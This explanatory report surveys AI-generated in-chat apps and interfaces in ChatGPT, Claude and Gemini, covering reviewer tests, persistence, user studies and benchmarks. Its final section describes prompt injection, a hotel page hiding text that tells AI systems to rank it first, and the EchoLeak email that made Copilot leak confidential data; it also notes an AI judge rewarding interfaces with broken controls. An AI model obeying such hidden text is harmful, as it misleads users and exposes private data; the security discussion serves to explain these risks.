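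The reviewers' different expectations can explain their different views on updating and persistence. If Caddy had judged the games as replacements for apps, most of them would presumably have lost marks for having no icon to open them from and no lasting high scores. If Pathak had judged the Formula 1 panel as an illustrated answer to "what's happening in Formula 1 this week?", it would have done fairly well, apart from the missing drivers. The timer, however, would have disappointed anyone who pressed the start button, whatever their expectations.

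### An interactive answer or a poor app

Pathak concluded that the feature organises dense information well, mostly with tabs, tables and questions, and that people who expect that will find it useful. But Pathak thought it wasn't close to replacing small apps, because it lacks the memory, permanence and reliability that make an app worth having.

The apps seem more useful than the word "gimmick" suggests. The best part of the Goa planner was the exchange of questions, after which the plan fitted what Pathak wanted to do. A long text answer could list the same restaurants, but the reader would have to search it for Tuesday's lunch. A coffee recipe with an adjustable quantity saves a small calculation each time someone changes the number of cups. Both tools take only a few seconds to request, so they can be worth making even for brief use.

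Defenders of the feature could add that OpenAI promised in its launch entry that the tools would be for use in the conversation, so it seems a little unfair to criticize a bill-splitting app for not having a home screen icon.

This defence doesn't work as well for the coffee guide. According to Pathak, ChatGPT offered the brewing companion, and the tool it built included a journal for notes. People expect a journal to save what they write. Someone who enters tasting notes for a week's coffees and then finds them gone has lost time because of the design, even though OpenAI described the feature modestly. It would have been better to leave the journal out or put a clear warning beside it, as ChatGPT did with the small print under the Formula 1 panel.

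The evidence so far suggests that these apps work better for tasks that end with the conversation than for tasks that continue after it. None of the results described gives much reason to think that an in-chat tool could replace a calendar or another app that people open every day.

### How much weight the tests can bear

One of Pathak's four tools had a plainly broken function, but four trials are too few to estimate how often tools break. If the four were a random sample of everything people request, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. They weren't a random sample, so even that wide range overstates how precisely the failure rate can be estimated from these results.

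The reviewers also didn't report making the same tool several times from scratch, even though a language model can answer the same request differently each time. The coffee timer came closest to a repeated trial, and it failed twice. The two builds probably weren't independent, since the model could see its first attempt in the conversation and may have copied the mistake. If they had been independent, and timers broke in one build out of five, two failures in a row would happen only 4 per cent of the time, which would suggest a more persistent fault.

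Showing that ChatGPT can build an app reliably takes more trials than one might expect. If a reviewer requested the same timer 20 times in new conversations and it worked every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A test of that size would take an afternoon and make a dull article, so it's understandable that journalists prefer to try several different things once. This variety also exposed the ten-orb mistake, which repeated requests for a coffee timer would not have done.

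Each test had only one user, a technology writer. Caddy knew what to do when code appeared instead of a game. Pathak knew to ask for a rebuild and which apps did the job better. People with less experience might give up sooner. They might also be more impressed, since they wouldn't have a Claude budgeting tool to compare with. Reviewers also usually stop testing when they have enough for an article, often long before they could tell whether a tool was still useful after a month.

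Reviewers ran all these tests before paying users moved to GPT-6.2 Sol, so a Plus subscriber who asks for a coffee timer today may get a better one. The results may be a closer guide for free users, whose model hasn't changed.

Some more recent reviews don't fill the gap because they test other products. In *I tested ChatGPT’s new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, for example, Caswell (2026) made a website for organising family life in about 15 minutes, but it was separate from ChatGPT rather than a tool inside a chat. Repeating Pathak's four requests on GPT-6.2 Sol would be more useful. The timer is most worth retesting, since a better model could plausibly fix it without any change to how ChatGPT stores data or connects to the outside world.

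## Making an app that lasts, in ChatGPT and elsewhere

A journal like the one in Pathak's coffee guide needs somewhere to store its notes. Most apps that people open more than once depend on storage or other parts that users don't see. OpenAI provides these parts in a separate feature, ChatGPT Sites, and Anthropic and Google have their own versions.

### What a family calendar needs

When two parents, two teenagers and a grandmother share a calendar, a dentist appointment that one parent enters has to appear on the others' phones and still be there next week. This is harder to build than the screen, which Intelligent UI could probably draw in seconds.

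The appointment therefore has to go into a database, which keeps records in a fixed form, here a title, a date, a time and a name. A browser can keep data on the device itself, in local storage. The parent who reopens the calendar on the same laptop would find the appointment, but the rest of the family wouldn't, because each device has its own storage. A shared calendar needs a database on a server, a computer that all their devices can reach over the internet. It also needs a rule for conflicting changes. If one parent moves the appointment to five while the other adds the dentist's phone number, a badly written program saves whichever version arrives last and loses the other parent's change.

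The calendar also needs an address that the family can bookmark, and the address should stay the same when the program changes.

Live information comes from outside the family. The school may move a parents' evening, or the football club may cancel a match. Somebody has to type in these changes unless the calendar is connected to the school's or club's data and has permission to read it.

User accounts identify who is using the program. Without them, anyone who found its web address could learn when the house will be empty. Accounts can also have different permissions, so the teenagers can add their own matches but can't delete a parent's work trip.

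An app still needs upkeep after it is built. A teenager leaves for university, the school changes its website, or a bug appears when the clocks go forward. Somebody has to notice the problem and fix it without erasing the existing appointments. The company behind an app from a store does most of this work, but the owner of a homemade app has to do it themselves, usually by asking the AI for another change.

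### Building one with ChatGPT Sites

ChatGPT Sites makes websites and small web apps from a description and runs them on OpenAI's servers. It launched around June 2026 (Sood, 2026, *Building websites with ChatGPT just got faster and more collaborative*), about four months before Intelligent UI.

OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* explains the steps. A subscriber opens Work on the web, or Work or Codex in the desktop app, and describes the calendar in a prompt that includes the word "website" or the tag @Sites. ChatGPT builds a preview, and the user tries it and asks for changes in ordinary language. Deploying the Site gives it an address. New Sites are private until the owner changes the setting. The addresses of personal Sites contain a random identifier by default, not the owner's username. An owner who has a domain name may be able to use that instead.

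To change the Site later, the owner can find it in ChatGPT's sidebar, or click "Edit site" on the published page, and describe the change. Saving a version doesn't publish it, so the owner can check a new layout before the grandmother sees it.

Each Site's database can hold up to 10 GB, enough for about 20 million appointments if each takes up 500 bytes. Uploaded files have no fixed limit per Site. OpenAI's *Building a shareable site* uses a similar example, a trip planner for a group of friends that can save votes, expenses and receipts.

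Live information is harder for a family to set up. Sites can use apps that visitors have connected to ChatGPT, such as a company's issue tracker, but only in supported workspaces (the shared accounts of a business or other organisation) whose administrators allow it. A family with one Plus subscription probably can't use this to bring in everyone's work diaries. On some accounts, owners can also schedule recurring tasks, such as a weekly one that looks up the school's term dates and adds them to the calendar. The task needs its own access to the database.

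Depending on the plan, the owner can share the Site with named people, a workspace or everyone on the internet. Named visitors sign in with their ChatGPT accounts. People outside the owner's workspace get view-only access, so they can't change the program. They could presumably still add an appointment through its form, as visitors to the trip planner cast votes.

In September, OpenAI added Build Together, a feature that Sood says lets several people edit and publish the same Site. But editors must belong to the same workspace, so if two parents have separate Plus accounts, only one of them may be able to change how the calendar works.

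OpenAI also prohibits sites that target children under 13 or process sensitive data such as protected health information. A calendar that lists a nine-year-old's swimming lessons is presumably acceptable, but a chore game designed for the nine-year-old would probably break the age rule.

Sites is available on Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, but not on Free or Go. Plus and Pro currently include hosting, with no fixed limit on the number of Sites, though overall usage and storage limits apply. Building and editing count toward the subscriber's Codex allowance. OpenAI is waiving hosting charges for Enterprise customers for now, and its wording suggests that the Plus and Pro terms could change too. Before entering a year of appointments, a family should find out what happens if the subscription lapses.

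Upkeep is probably the hardest part for a non-programmer. Suppose the owner asks ChatGPT to merge the calendar's "parent" and "child" fields into one called "person". Publishing can change the database before the new version goes live, and some of the changes may remain even if publishing fails. If the new version is faulty, the owner can go back to the old one, but this restores the code and not the database, so the old code may look for a "child" field that no longer exists.

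OpenAI advises owners to review changes to the database before publishing, which is hard for someone who chose Sites to avoid code. A more practical precaution is to ask for a way to download all the appointments, and to use it before every major change. Sood reports that ChatGPT can now inspect a Site's database, which should make some faults easier to trace. The owner still has to deal with them, since OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites* makes the owner responsible for the Site and its content.

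### A family website in 15 minutes

The closest thing to a public test of the family calendar is the family website that Caswell made in 15 minutes with GPT-6.2 Astra. The headline of the 18 November 2026 Tom's Guide article calls it a website "I'd actually use".

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects. Astra is available in Work and Codex, where people make Sites, so Caswell's website was probably a Site.

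The test is encouraging mainly because it took one prompt. A family organiser has more parts than a bill splitter, and Pathak couldn't get a working coffee timer in two attempts. But Pathak used an earlier model and a different feature, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from Astra and how much from giving the model more time and a place to store data.

Caswell's verdict is also a prediction, since nobody can know after 15 minutes whether a family will still use an organiser in March. The most damaging faults in a shared calendar tend to appear late, such as when two people change the same entry, a weekly event shifts by an hour after the clocks change, or an update loses some old records. A reviewer could look for some of these in an afternoon. As a good first check, OpenAI suggests submitting a sample entry, reloading the page to see whether it is still there, and then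 using a second account to confirm that it shows only the right records.

### Claude's artifacts

Anthropic's equivalent is the artifact. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* includes documents, slides, dashboards and small interactive tools in its definition. An artifact opens beside the conversation, and Claude saves it in an Artifacts tab. The current kind dates from 16 September 2026. Older artifacts still work but have tighter limits, so advice from earlier in the year may be out of date.

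Anyone can make an artifact, even on the free plan, but storing data in one requires a paid plan. By default, each artifact can hold 100 MB or 25,000 records, whichever comes first. These limits are far lower than a Site's, but they are plenty for a calendar. A family that added ten appointments a day, each as its own 500-byte record, would take almost seven years to reach 25,000 records and would have used only about 12.5 MB.

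Whoever builds the artifact chooses between personal storage, which keeps each user's data private, as a diary needs, and shared storage, which lets everyone work with the same data, as a family calendar needs. Someone who asks for "a calendar" without mentioning the family could easily get personal storage by mistake.

A parent on an individual plan who sends the family a link to the calendar would be the only one able to fill it in. According to Anthropic's *Share artifacts*, people outside the owner's organisation who have only the link can read saved information only if they sign in to Claude, and they can't change it. On individual plans, everyone except the owner counts as outside the organisation.

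Email invitations, which are still in beta, look more suitable. The owner can let each person view, comment or edit, and each person needs a Claude account with the same email address. Editing permission should be enough to add an appointment, but it also lets a teenager redesign the calendar. It is less clear whether someone with view-only permission could add one. Anthropic lists storage as available on the web and in the desktop program but not in its phone apps, which is awkward for a calendar people check when they are out.

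Artifacts handle live information well, at least for their owner, because they can read from and write to connected apps, including Google Calendar. A parent could ask Claude for a new front end to an existing Google Calendar that lays out the week by person. The appointments would stay in Google's database, so the family would still have them if the artifact broke. But each viewer has to use their own connected apps, and features that use connected apps don't work for people outside the owner's organisation. On an individual plan, the new front end would work only for the parent who made it.

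A company's staff have fewer of these problems because colleagues on a Team or Enterprise plan belong to the same organisation. The same is largely true of connected apps in ChatGPT Sites. Both companies seem to have designed their live data features for workplaces, and these features don't suit households well.

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also get the code. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude normally writes the page to an HTML or Markdown file before publishing it. Later versions appear at the same address, and anyone who has the page open sees the update immediately.

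### Gemini's generated interfaces and Canvas

Google separates quick visual answers from apps more clearly. Gemini has two experimental features for quick answers, though a given user may have only one of them, according to Google's *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps*. Visual layout arranges information like a magazine, with photos and interactive parts. Dynamic view goes further by creating a custom interface for each prompt, however short, according to Google Research's *Generative UI*. The model designs and codes the result, according to Google's help page, whereas OpenAI's model works from a library.

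Android Authority's *Gemini's Dynamic View is great, just don't use it for every prompt* (2025) found dynamic view useful for planning and learning but too slow for requests that text could answer just as well. The review appeared about a week after launch, and Google may have made dynamic view faster since. As of spring 2026, users had to choose dynamic view from a menu, and it didn't work in Gemini's mobile app.

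Google offers Canvas, a workspace inside Gemini, for making apps. Google's *Here are 4 things you didn’t know you could do with Gemini* (2026) promotes it for web apps, study tools and editing text. Rojas's *Google details four lesser known Gemini Canvas features* (2026) summarises the office examples, which include turning spreadsheets into sales trackers, pricing calculators and task lists. Canvas can also start from a drawing, according to GadgetBond's *Google brings sketch-to-app creation to Gemini* (2026), so a family might photograph the paper calendar on its fridge and ask for a working version.

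Canvas gives users direct access to the code. Graduate School USA's *Canvas, Memory, and Usage Controls in Gemini* describes switching between the code and a live preview of a task tracker that Canvas produced in a few moments. The tracker kept tasks in local storage, so it would save them on one laptop but couldn't share them with the rest of a household.

Canvas can do better than this if the user asks. When an app needs lasting storage, Gemini creates a database for it, according to Google's *Canvas safety and security in Gemini Apps*. If users share data, the database is public, and anyone with the app's link can read and edit everything in it. This makes the family calendar very easy to share, because the grandmother needs only the link, but a stranger who got the link could also see when the family is away or delete the dentist appointment. In Claude, by contrast, visitors who have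 only the link can't change anything.

The Canvas in Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for organisations, is more limited. Google's *Create documents, slides, and web apps in Canvas* states that its web apps are single HTML files with no database and no managed hosting. Employees can share the apps with colleagues, but the apps keep data only for the browser session. An employee who has built a working calendar in Canvas at home could be surprised when the same request at work produces one that loses its entries after the session ends.

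### How the products compare

The table gives the position in late 2026, as far as published sources settle it. "Paid" refers to the company's subscription plans.

| | Intelligent UI | ChatGPT Sites | Claude artifacts | Gemini Canvas | Gemini dynamic view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Seconds for a bill splitter | About 15 minutes in one test, probably of Sites | Unknown | A few moments in one example | Slower than text, no figure |
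| Persistence | Some within a conversation, none between conversations | Database up to 10 GB, plus files | 100 MB or 25,000 records, paid plans | Database when needed, none in Gemini Enterprise | Unknown |
| Sharing | Unknown | Named people, a workspace or the public | Link or email invitation, paid plans | Public link, or within the organisation in Gemini Enterprise | Unknown |
| Live data | No updating in the Formula 1 test | Connected apps in some workspaces, scheduled tasks on some accounts | Each viewer's connected apps, paid plans | Limited in Gemini Enterprise, otherwise unknown | Unknown |
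| Access to the code | Unknown | Unknown | HTML file in Claude Code, HTML export for designs | Yes | Unknown |
| Price | All plans, including Free | Hosting included in Plus and Pro, building uses the Codex allowance | Free to make, paid to store data | Unknown | Unknown |

Sites looks like the best match for the family calendar. It offers shared storage and a private address, and invited relatives can probably add appointments without being able to change the program. Its main disadvantages are that it requires a paid plan and that the calendar's owner may not be able to move the code elsewhere. Canvas would suit people who want the code or the simplest sharing, if they don't mind who reads the data. These judgements rest almost entirely on the companies' descriptions, and a test with five relatives and five phones might well change the ranking.

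### Seconds now or an app that stays

A lasting app takes longer to make because the model has to write a program, set up a database and put both on a server, and the owner should test the app before other people rely on it. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends partly on how often people will use the app, but more on how much information they will put into it.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a bill splitter takes 20 seconds to request in a chat and 10 seconds to open as a Site. If the Site takes 15 minutes to build, it saves time only after 90 meals, or nearly two years of eating out once a week. Now suppose a calendar holds 40 appointments that take 15 seconds each to enter, or 10 minutes in total. The user would have to enter all 40 again for each new in-chat calendar. Building the Site and entering the appointments once takes 25 minutes, so the Site saves time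 by the third use.

These calculations leave out upkeep. At one meal a week, the permanent bill splitter saves less than nine minutes a year, so a single ten-minute repair would cancel that year's saving. However, nobody has to watch the screen for the whole 15 minutes while ChatGPT builds the app.

Mistakes also do more harm in an app that lasts. A user loses very little if an in-chat planner leaves out a restaurant. But a family whose shared calendar drops one appointment in a hundred may be worse off than with a paper calendar, because everyone has stopped checking anywhere else.

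People don't have to decide at the start whether they want a Site. OpenAI suggests mentioning @Sites in an existing conversation, for example after a group has settled its dates and reservations. A family could try a quick version first, find that they want a colour for each person and a column for lifts to practice, and then ask for a Site.

Most families would be better off with an ordinary calendar app, which already has storage, accounts and a company to maintain it. A homemade one makes more sense for a family with unusual needs, such as fitting alternating custody weeks around a nurse's shift rota.

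## Experiments comparing generated interfaces with text answers

A reviewer who asks ChatGPT for a trip planner sees only the planner, but an experiment can produce both an interface and a text answer for the same request and compare them. In most of these comparisons, people preferred the interface, often by a wide margin. Far fewer studies have measured whether people learn more, decide better or catch more mistakes with an interface, and their results are mixed. No published experiment seems to have tested Intelligent UI itself, so this evidence comes from similar systems.

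### How a preference rate works

Most of the preference studies use pairwise comparison. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks one or calls it a tie. The interface's preference rate is the number of comparisons it won divided by the total, including ties.

When several people rate each request, researchers can count every vote or let the majority decide. The two methods can give different rates, as in this invented example with three raters:

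| Request | Votes for the interface | Votes for text | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan a weekend trip | 3 | 0 | Interface |
| Adjust a recipe | 2 | 1 | Interface |
| Compare two phones | 2 | 1 | Interface |
| Translate a sentence | 1 | 2 | Text |
| Check whether 897 is prime | 0 | 3 | Text |

The interface got 8 of the 15 votes (53 per cent) but won 3 of the 5 requests (60 per cent). Majority voting tends to widen a lead. If each rater independently had a 70 per cent chance of choosing the interface, a majority of three would choose it 78 per cent of the time.

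The rate also doesn't measure how strongly raters hold their preferences, so a rater who slightly prefers the interface's colours counts the same as one who finds the text useless.

### Which answers people preferred

In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared generated interfaces with text answers on 100 requests in ten subject areas, such as translation and business strategy. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 wrote the requests and powered the researchers' system. The system planned an interface, wrote the web code, scored the result and revised it up to five times. The 428 raters were American chatbot users with at least a bachelor's degree. Three of them judged each pair of responses, and the majority vote decided the result.

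Google Research tested its system on a random sample of about 100 requests from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and another 100 that it selected itself, including the question about 897. The system wrote a complete web page for each request. Two raters judged each comparison between that page and an alternative, such as a normal chatbot answer with headings and tables or a page that a freelance web developer had made for the same request.

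| Study and requests | Alternative | Preferred the interface | Tie | Preferred the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, 100 written by Claude | Text from Claude 3.7 | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| Chen and colleagues, same requests | Text from GPT-4o | 69% | 1% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, 380 from participants | Text from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8% | 8.2% | 41.1% |
| Google Research, LMArena requests | Formatted text | 82.8% | 3.3% | 13.9% |
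| Google Research, its own requests | Formatted text | 90.5% | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| Google Research, LMArena requests | Page by a human expert | 35.3% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| Google Research, its own requests | Page by a human expert | 30.0% | 14.5% | 55.5% |

Chen and colleagues report "up to a 72% improvement in human preference" in their abstract. The figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the 84 per cent who preferred the interface and the 12 per cent who preferred Claude's text.

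The 84 per cent figure may also overstate the interface's advantage. Claude included an artifact in 26 per cent of its answers, and the researchers deleted these to leave only text. This kept the formats separate but probably removed the most useful part of some answers. GPT-4o's text did much better, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its good structure. The 69 per cent result against GPT-4o looks like the fairer comparison.

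The interface's lead was much smaller when people brought their own requests. In a follow-up, 76 participants each supplied five things they would normally ask a chatbot, then compared an interface with a text answer for each. They preferred the interface in 193 comparisons and the text in 156, with 31 ties. This lead would only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance if all 380 judgements were independent, and judgements from the same person probably aren't.

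People's own requests included personal and emotional ones, which the 100 test requests mostly lacked. But the follow-up also used a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for both formats, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the requests. The follow-up is still the best available guide to ordinary use. About 30 per cent of participants strongly preferred the interface, choosing it for at least four of their five requests, while 18 per cent strongly preferred text.

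### Where text did better

Raters' preferences varied greatly by subject. They chose the interface for 94 per cent of requests about data analysis and visualisation, but for only half of those about advanced AI. Chen and colleagues suspect that mathematical explanations in that area work better as ordinary prose. Raters also preferred text for some easier tasks, such as designing a high-school mathematics curriculum, because it set out the steps clearly. One rater found the interface complex and unfamiliar compared with a chatbot.

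Appearance seems to explain much of the preference for the interface. Raters preferred it to GPT-4o's text by 80 per cent to 13 on appearance, but by only 54 to 41 on how efficiently it would help someone finish the task. Raters judged efficiency by impression, and nobody timed them doing the work.

Raters preferred pages made by freelancers to those made by the model, but not overwhelmingly. Google Research paid the freelancers $100 to $130 per page and let them use AI tools, and each page typically took them three to five hours. Raters preferred the model's page in 35.3 per cent of cases and rated the two equal in 14.7 per cent. The paper adds these figures together when it describes the model's pages as at least comparable to the freelancers' in half of cases. This is a strong result given that the model writes a page in a minute or two.

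### The time spent waiting

Neither study made raters wait for the interface. Google Research showed them finished pages and stated that generation time was not a factor. Its system often needed a minute or two, though streaming could roughly halve the wait before people could start using the page. Chen and colleagues' system could take several minutes because of its repeated revisions.

The preference rates therefore apply to two answers that are both ready. Someone who wants to know whether 897 is prime might like an attractive page about prime numbers, but not enough to wait a minute for it when text could give the answer almost immediately. (It isn't prime, because 897 = 3 × 13 × 23.)

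Leaving out the wait matters less for Intelligent UI, which made Pathak's bill splitter in a couple of seconds. But the extra minutes in the experiments improved quality somewhat. When Chen and colleagues compared their full system with a simpler version that never revised the interface it wrote, the full system won by 78 per cent to 17. ChatGPT has little time for revision if it answers in seconds, although a model with special training may need less revision.

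### Whether the tools worked

A rater can like a tool without noticing that a button is broken, so several groups have built benchmarks in which software operates the tools and checks what happens.

*MINIAPPBENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 500 tasks, most of them AI-written variations on real users' requests. An AI judge read each app's code, clicked through the app in a browser and scored how well it met the request, how well it was built and how it behaved. An app had to score at least 0.8 out of 1 on all three to pass. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, passed 45 per cent of the time, and the average across models was 17 per cent. The judge agreed with human experts on over 90 per cent of the apps they checked, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the low pass rates.

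GPT-5.2 passed about 70 per cent of the easy tasks and 19 per cent of the hard ones. In one failure, a simulator that should have covered a week stopped after five days. A user could easily miss this, just as a player might miss that Caddy's haunted maze did not enforce its ten-orb rule.

A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro passed only 28 per cent. When Google Research compared five models for generating its pages, Gemini 3 got the best ratings and produced no output errors. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues selected requests that need working logic, and Google's system had web search, image tools and, in an early version, about 3,000 words of instructions. Still, a page can have no output errors and get good ratings while getting the task wrong.

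*I-WebGenBench* (2026) found a similar gap with 201 scientific web apps. Models often wrote apps that built successfully but didn't respond properly to the user, mainly because the code to handle clicks and other actions was missing.

GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and GPT-6 would presumably score higher on both benchmarks.

### Finishing a task with a form or a conversation

Neither benchmark includes text answers. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Microsoft Research and elsewhere, compares generated interfaces with text on 300 tasks, such as changing a flight booking. An AI plays the customer, whose opening request leaves out several details. One system generates a form to collect them, and three others ask in text. A task succeeds only if the booking database ends up exactly right.

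The form-based system beat all three text systems with seven of nine models when each system had three attempts and needed to succeed only once. A text system did best with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

A real customer would hope to succeed on the first attempt, so the average over all attempts is more relevant. By that measure, forms never beat the best text system by more than three percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 35.7 per cent with forms and 33.6 per cent with text. Both rates are poor for a booking service, though the researchers deliberately made the requests ambiguous.

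The systems also differed in how they divided up the work, so the lead can't be attributed to the form alone. In an analysis of four models, about half the failures came from forms that the simulated customer couldn't use successfully. For example, one form had a menu that allowed only one choice when the customer needed several. In a text conversation, the customer could have named them all.

The same paper reports a more favorable result from human reviewers, who needed an average of 1.2 rounds of dialogue with the generated forms and 3.4 with text. However, the researchers used only 100 tasks in which the form had already worked in all three attempts, so the result shows how much typing a good form can save but not how often a generated form will be good.

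In the training experiments, an AI judge could give high marks to plausible interfaces with broken controls, so the researchers compared its marks with completed tasks and revised the scoring rules. The scores GPT-6's interfaces received in training could have had the same weakness.

### Decisions, speed and learning

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) tested 134 people who make decisions in industry. Each used either a chatbot or a dashboard of factory data to complete three increasingly complex tasks. Neither format led to consistently more accurate decisions. Chatbot users finished the less demanding tasks faster and reported less mental effort overall, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder.

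This result seems to conflict with the preference studies, at least for simple questions. But the dashboard was ready-made, and the user had to find the relevant chart in it. A generated interface could show only the chart that answers the question, which might reduce the chatbot's advantage.

*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested DOMSteer, a system that helps people by changing the controls of the web program they are already using. People took an average of 182 seconds per task with DOMSteer and 242 seconds with a chat assistant. Accuracy was 100 per cent with DOMSteer and 91.7 per cent with chat, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. DOMSteer had a working program to start from, while Intelligent UI has to make one.

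The most informative study on learning is a randomised trial with 124 people, reported in *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026). Participants studied cell division with a chatbot that answered in text and images, the same chatbot without images, or a tool for searching the textbook. On a ten-question test afterwards, they averaged 7.24 with text and images, 6.77 with the search tool and 6.55 with text alone. Only the difference between the two chatbots was statistically significant.

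People rated the text-only chatbot as more engaging and easier to use than the search tool, but they scored no better with it. So people don't necessarily learn more from a format they enjoy more. The trial is weaker evidence for interactive tools, because the better chatbot added textbook pictures rather than working controls. In addition, seven of the ten test questions were visual, which probably favoured the group that had seen pictures.

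*From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (2026) tested interactive explanations of mathematical proofs with only eight people. They clearly preferred the interactive format to a standard chatbot. Their average quiz scores were 80.0 per cent with it and 77.5 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group.

### Catching a wrong answer

A polished calculator might make people less likely to question its result, though good controls might help them check it. There are few experiments on this, and the results of the closest one favour interactive displays.

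In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues showed 125 undergraduates AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student judged ten solutions in a single format and tried to identify the faulty step in any that seemed wrong. One group read ordinary text. The other three could use buttons to move through the steps, which appeared as highlighted text for one group, simplified code for another and a diagram for the third.

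| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat text on both measures of accuracy. None of the differences in time between pairs of formats was statistically significant. (The paper prints an identical overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake, so the comparisons between pairs are the better guide.)

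The scores in the first column can be misleading because nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent, higher than any group's average. Identifying the faulty step is better evidence, because a student can't locate the error just by calling every solution wrong. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, which would matter a lot if most of ChatGPT's tools are right.

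The students also knew they were looking for mistakes, and the displays showed every step of the reasoning. Someone splitting a bill usually has neither advantage. The findings support asking ChatGPT for its intermediate figures, but they don't show that a calculator that hides those figures is safer than a text answer.

Chen and colleagues warn that a polished, tool-like presentation could make people overconfident in false information. In their study, 86.5 per cent of the raters who commented on credibility or professionalism preferred the interface to the text answer, even though many acknowledged that both were reasonable. The researchers didn't plant errors to test whether the interface made people overconfident.

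Research on other AI systems suggests that many people don't check the output much. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried a tool for reviewing scientific literature said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. They also rated the tool as easy to use. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless people learned the right answers. Those experiments used text conversations, but users of a savings calculator are in a similar position because they may not learn for years whether its forecast was correct.

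Showing more information on the screen doesn't reliably stop people from relying on wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when there were links to sources. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that showed the evidence for an AI's claims lowered people's stated trust but didn't significantly change how much they relied on the AI in their own writing. A small warning under a ChatGPT calculator might similarly make people say they are cautious without getting them to check the result.

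### What carries over to Intelligent UI

The preference for interfaces probably carries over to GPT-6, at least for planning, comparing options and exploring data. Two groups found this preference with different models and requests, and the tasks resemble those that went well in the reviewers' tests. The size of the preference is much harder to predict, because GPT-6 can presumably make better interfaces than Claude 3.7 but can also write better text than GPT-4o.

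The systems also differ in how they build interfaces. Google Research let its model write freeform web code and contrasted this with "Templated UI", where a model fills in ready-made widgets from a fixed library. Intelligent UI is closer to the second kind, so it may lose some of the originality that the raters liked. The system from Chen and colleagues falls in between, because it gave the model reusable parts such as maps and calculators but still had it write the code.

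*When Interfaces Speak* is the closest match in how the interfaces were built, because its model assembled forms from an existing component library. It also found the smallest advantage over text. The study measured completed bookings instead of preference, so this doesn't prove that libraries are worse, but it does suggest that a model can assemble reliable components into the wrong form.

Both systems in the preference studies made an interface for every request, while OpenAI's GPT-6 first decides whether text is enough. This is an important advantage, because with the participants' own requests, always building an interface gave people the format they liked less about 41 per cent of the time. A model that chose well could avoid many of those cases, so the quality of the choice may matter as much as the quality of the interfaces. The internal evaluations OpenAI has published don't show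 how often GPT-6 chooses well.

None of these experiments tested whether people came back to a tool the next week. In an early set of instructions, Google Research told the model not to use the browser's storage, so those pages couldn't have saved entries in a coffee journal.

Testing Intelligent UI directly wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers could ask several hundred people to compare two telecoms contracts, randomly giving each person either an interactive calculator or a text answer from the same model. For half of each group, the calculator or text would leave out a fee that appears in the contracts. The researchers could then measure how many people chose the cheaper contract, how long they took and how many noticed the missing fee. They could also ask which answer people liked better.

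## Security flaws and manipulative design in generated apps

A generated app can finish its task correctly and still harm the person using it. How much harm it can do depends mostly on what it can access. A bill splitter that uses nothing outside the conversation can do little more than give the wrong share or start with a tip that's too high. A trip planner built from web pages is also exposed to whatever is on those pages, including text meant to trick the model. A published calendar with a database could show strangers when a family is away.

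Most research on security flaws concerns stand-alone apps like the calendar, so it's a poor guide to in-chat tools, which lack some of the parts that leak data.

### How prompt injection could reach a trip planner

Prompt injection is text hidden in a web page or file that an AI model mistakes for its user's instructions. Cross (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that it works because a language model receives everything as one stream of tokens. Developers train models to give some sources more authority than others, but no physical barrier separates commands from text the model is only supposed to read.

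Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to plan a weekend in Lisbon, and it reads a dozen web pages about hotels. On one of those pages, the hotel's owner has added a line telling any AI system to rank that hotel first, in white text on a white background so that human visitors won't see it. If the model follows this instruction, the hotel appears at the top of the generated planner, with the same card and button as the others. The user has no obvious reason to suspect anything, because a ranked list looks like the result of a fair comparison.

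Prompt injection can do worse than produce a bad hotel recommendation. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term in 2022, is most worried about systems that combine untrusted text with private data and a way to send that data out. Cross describes a real example, a flaw called EchoLeak that became public in mid-2025. An email with hidden text could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak confidential data. The recipient didn't have to click on anything, because Copilot processed the email in the background.

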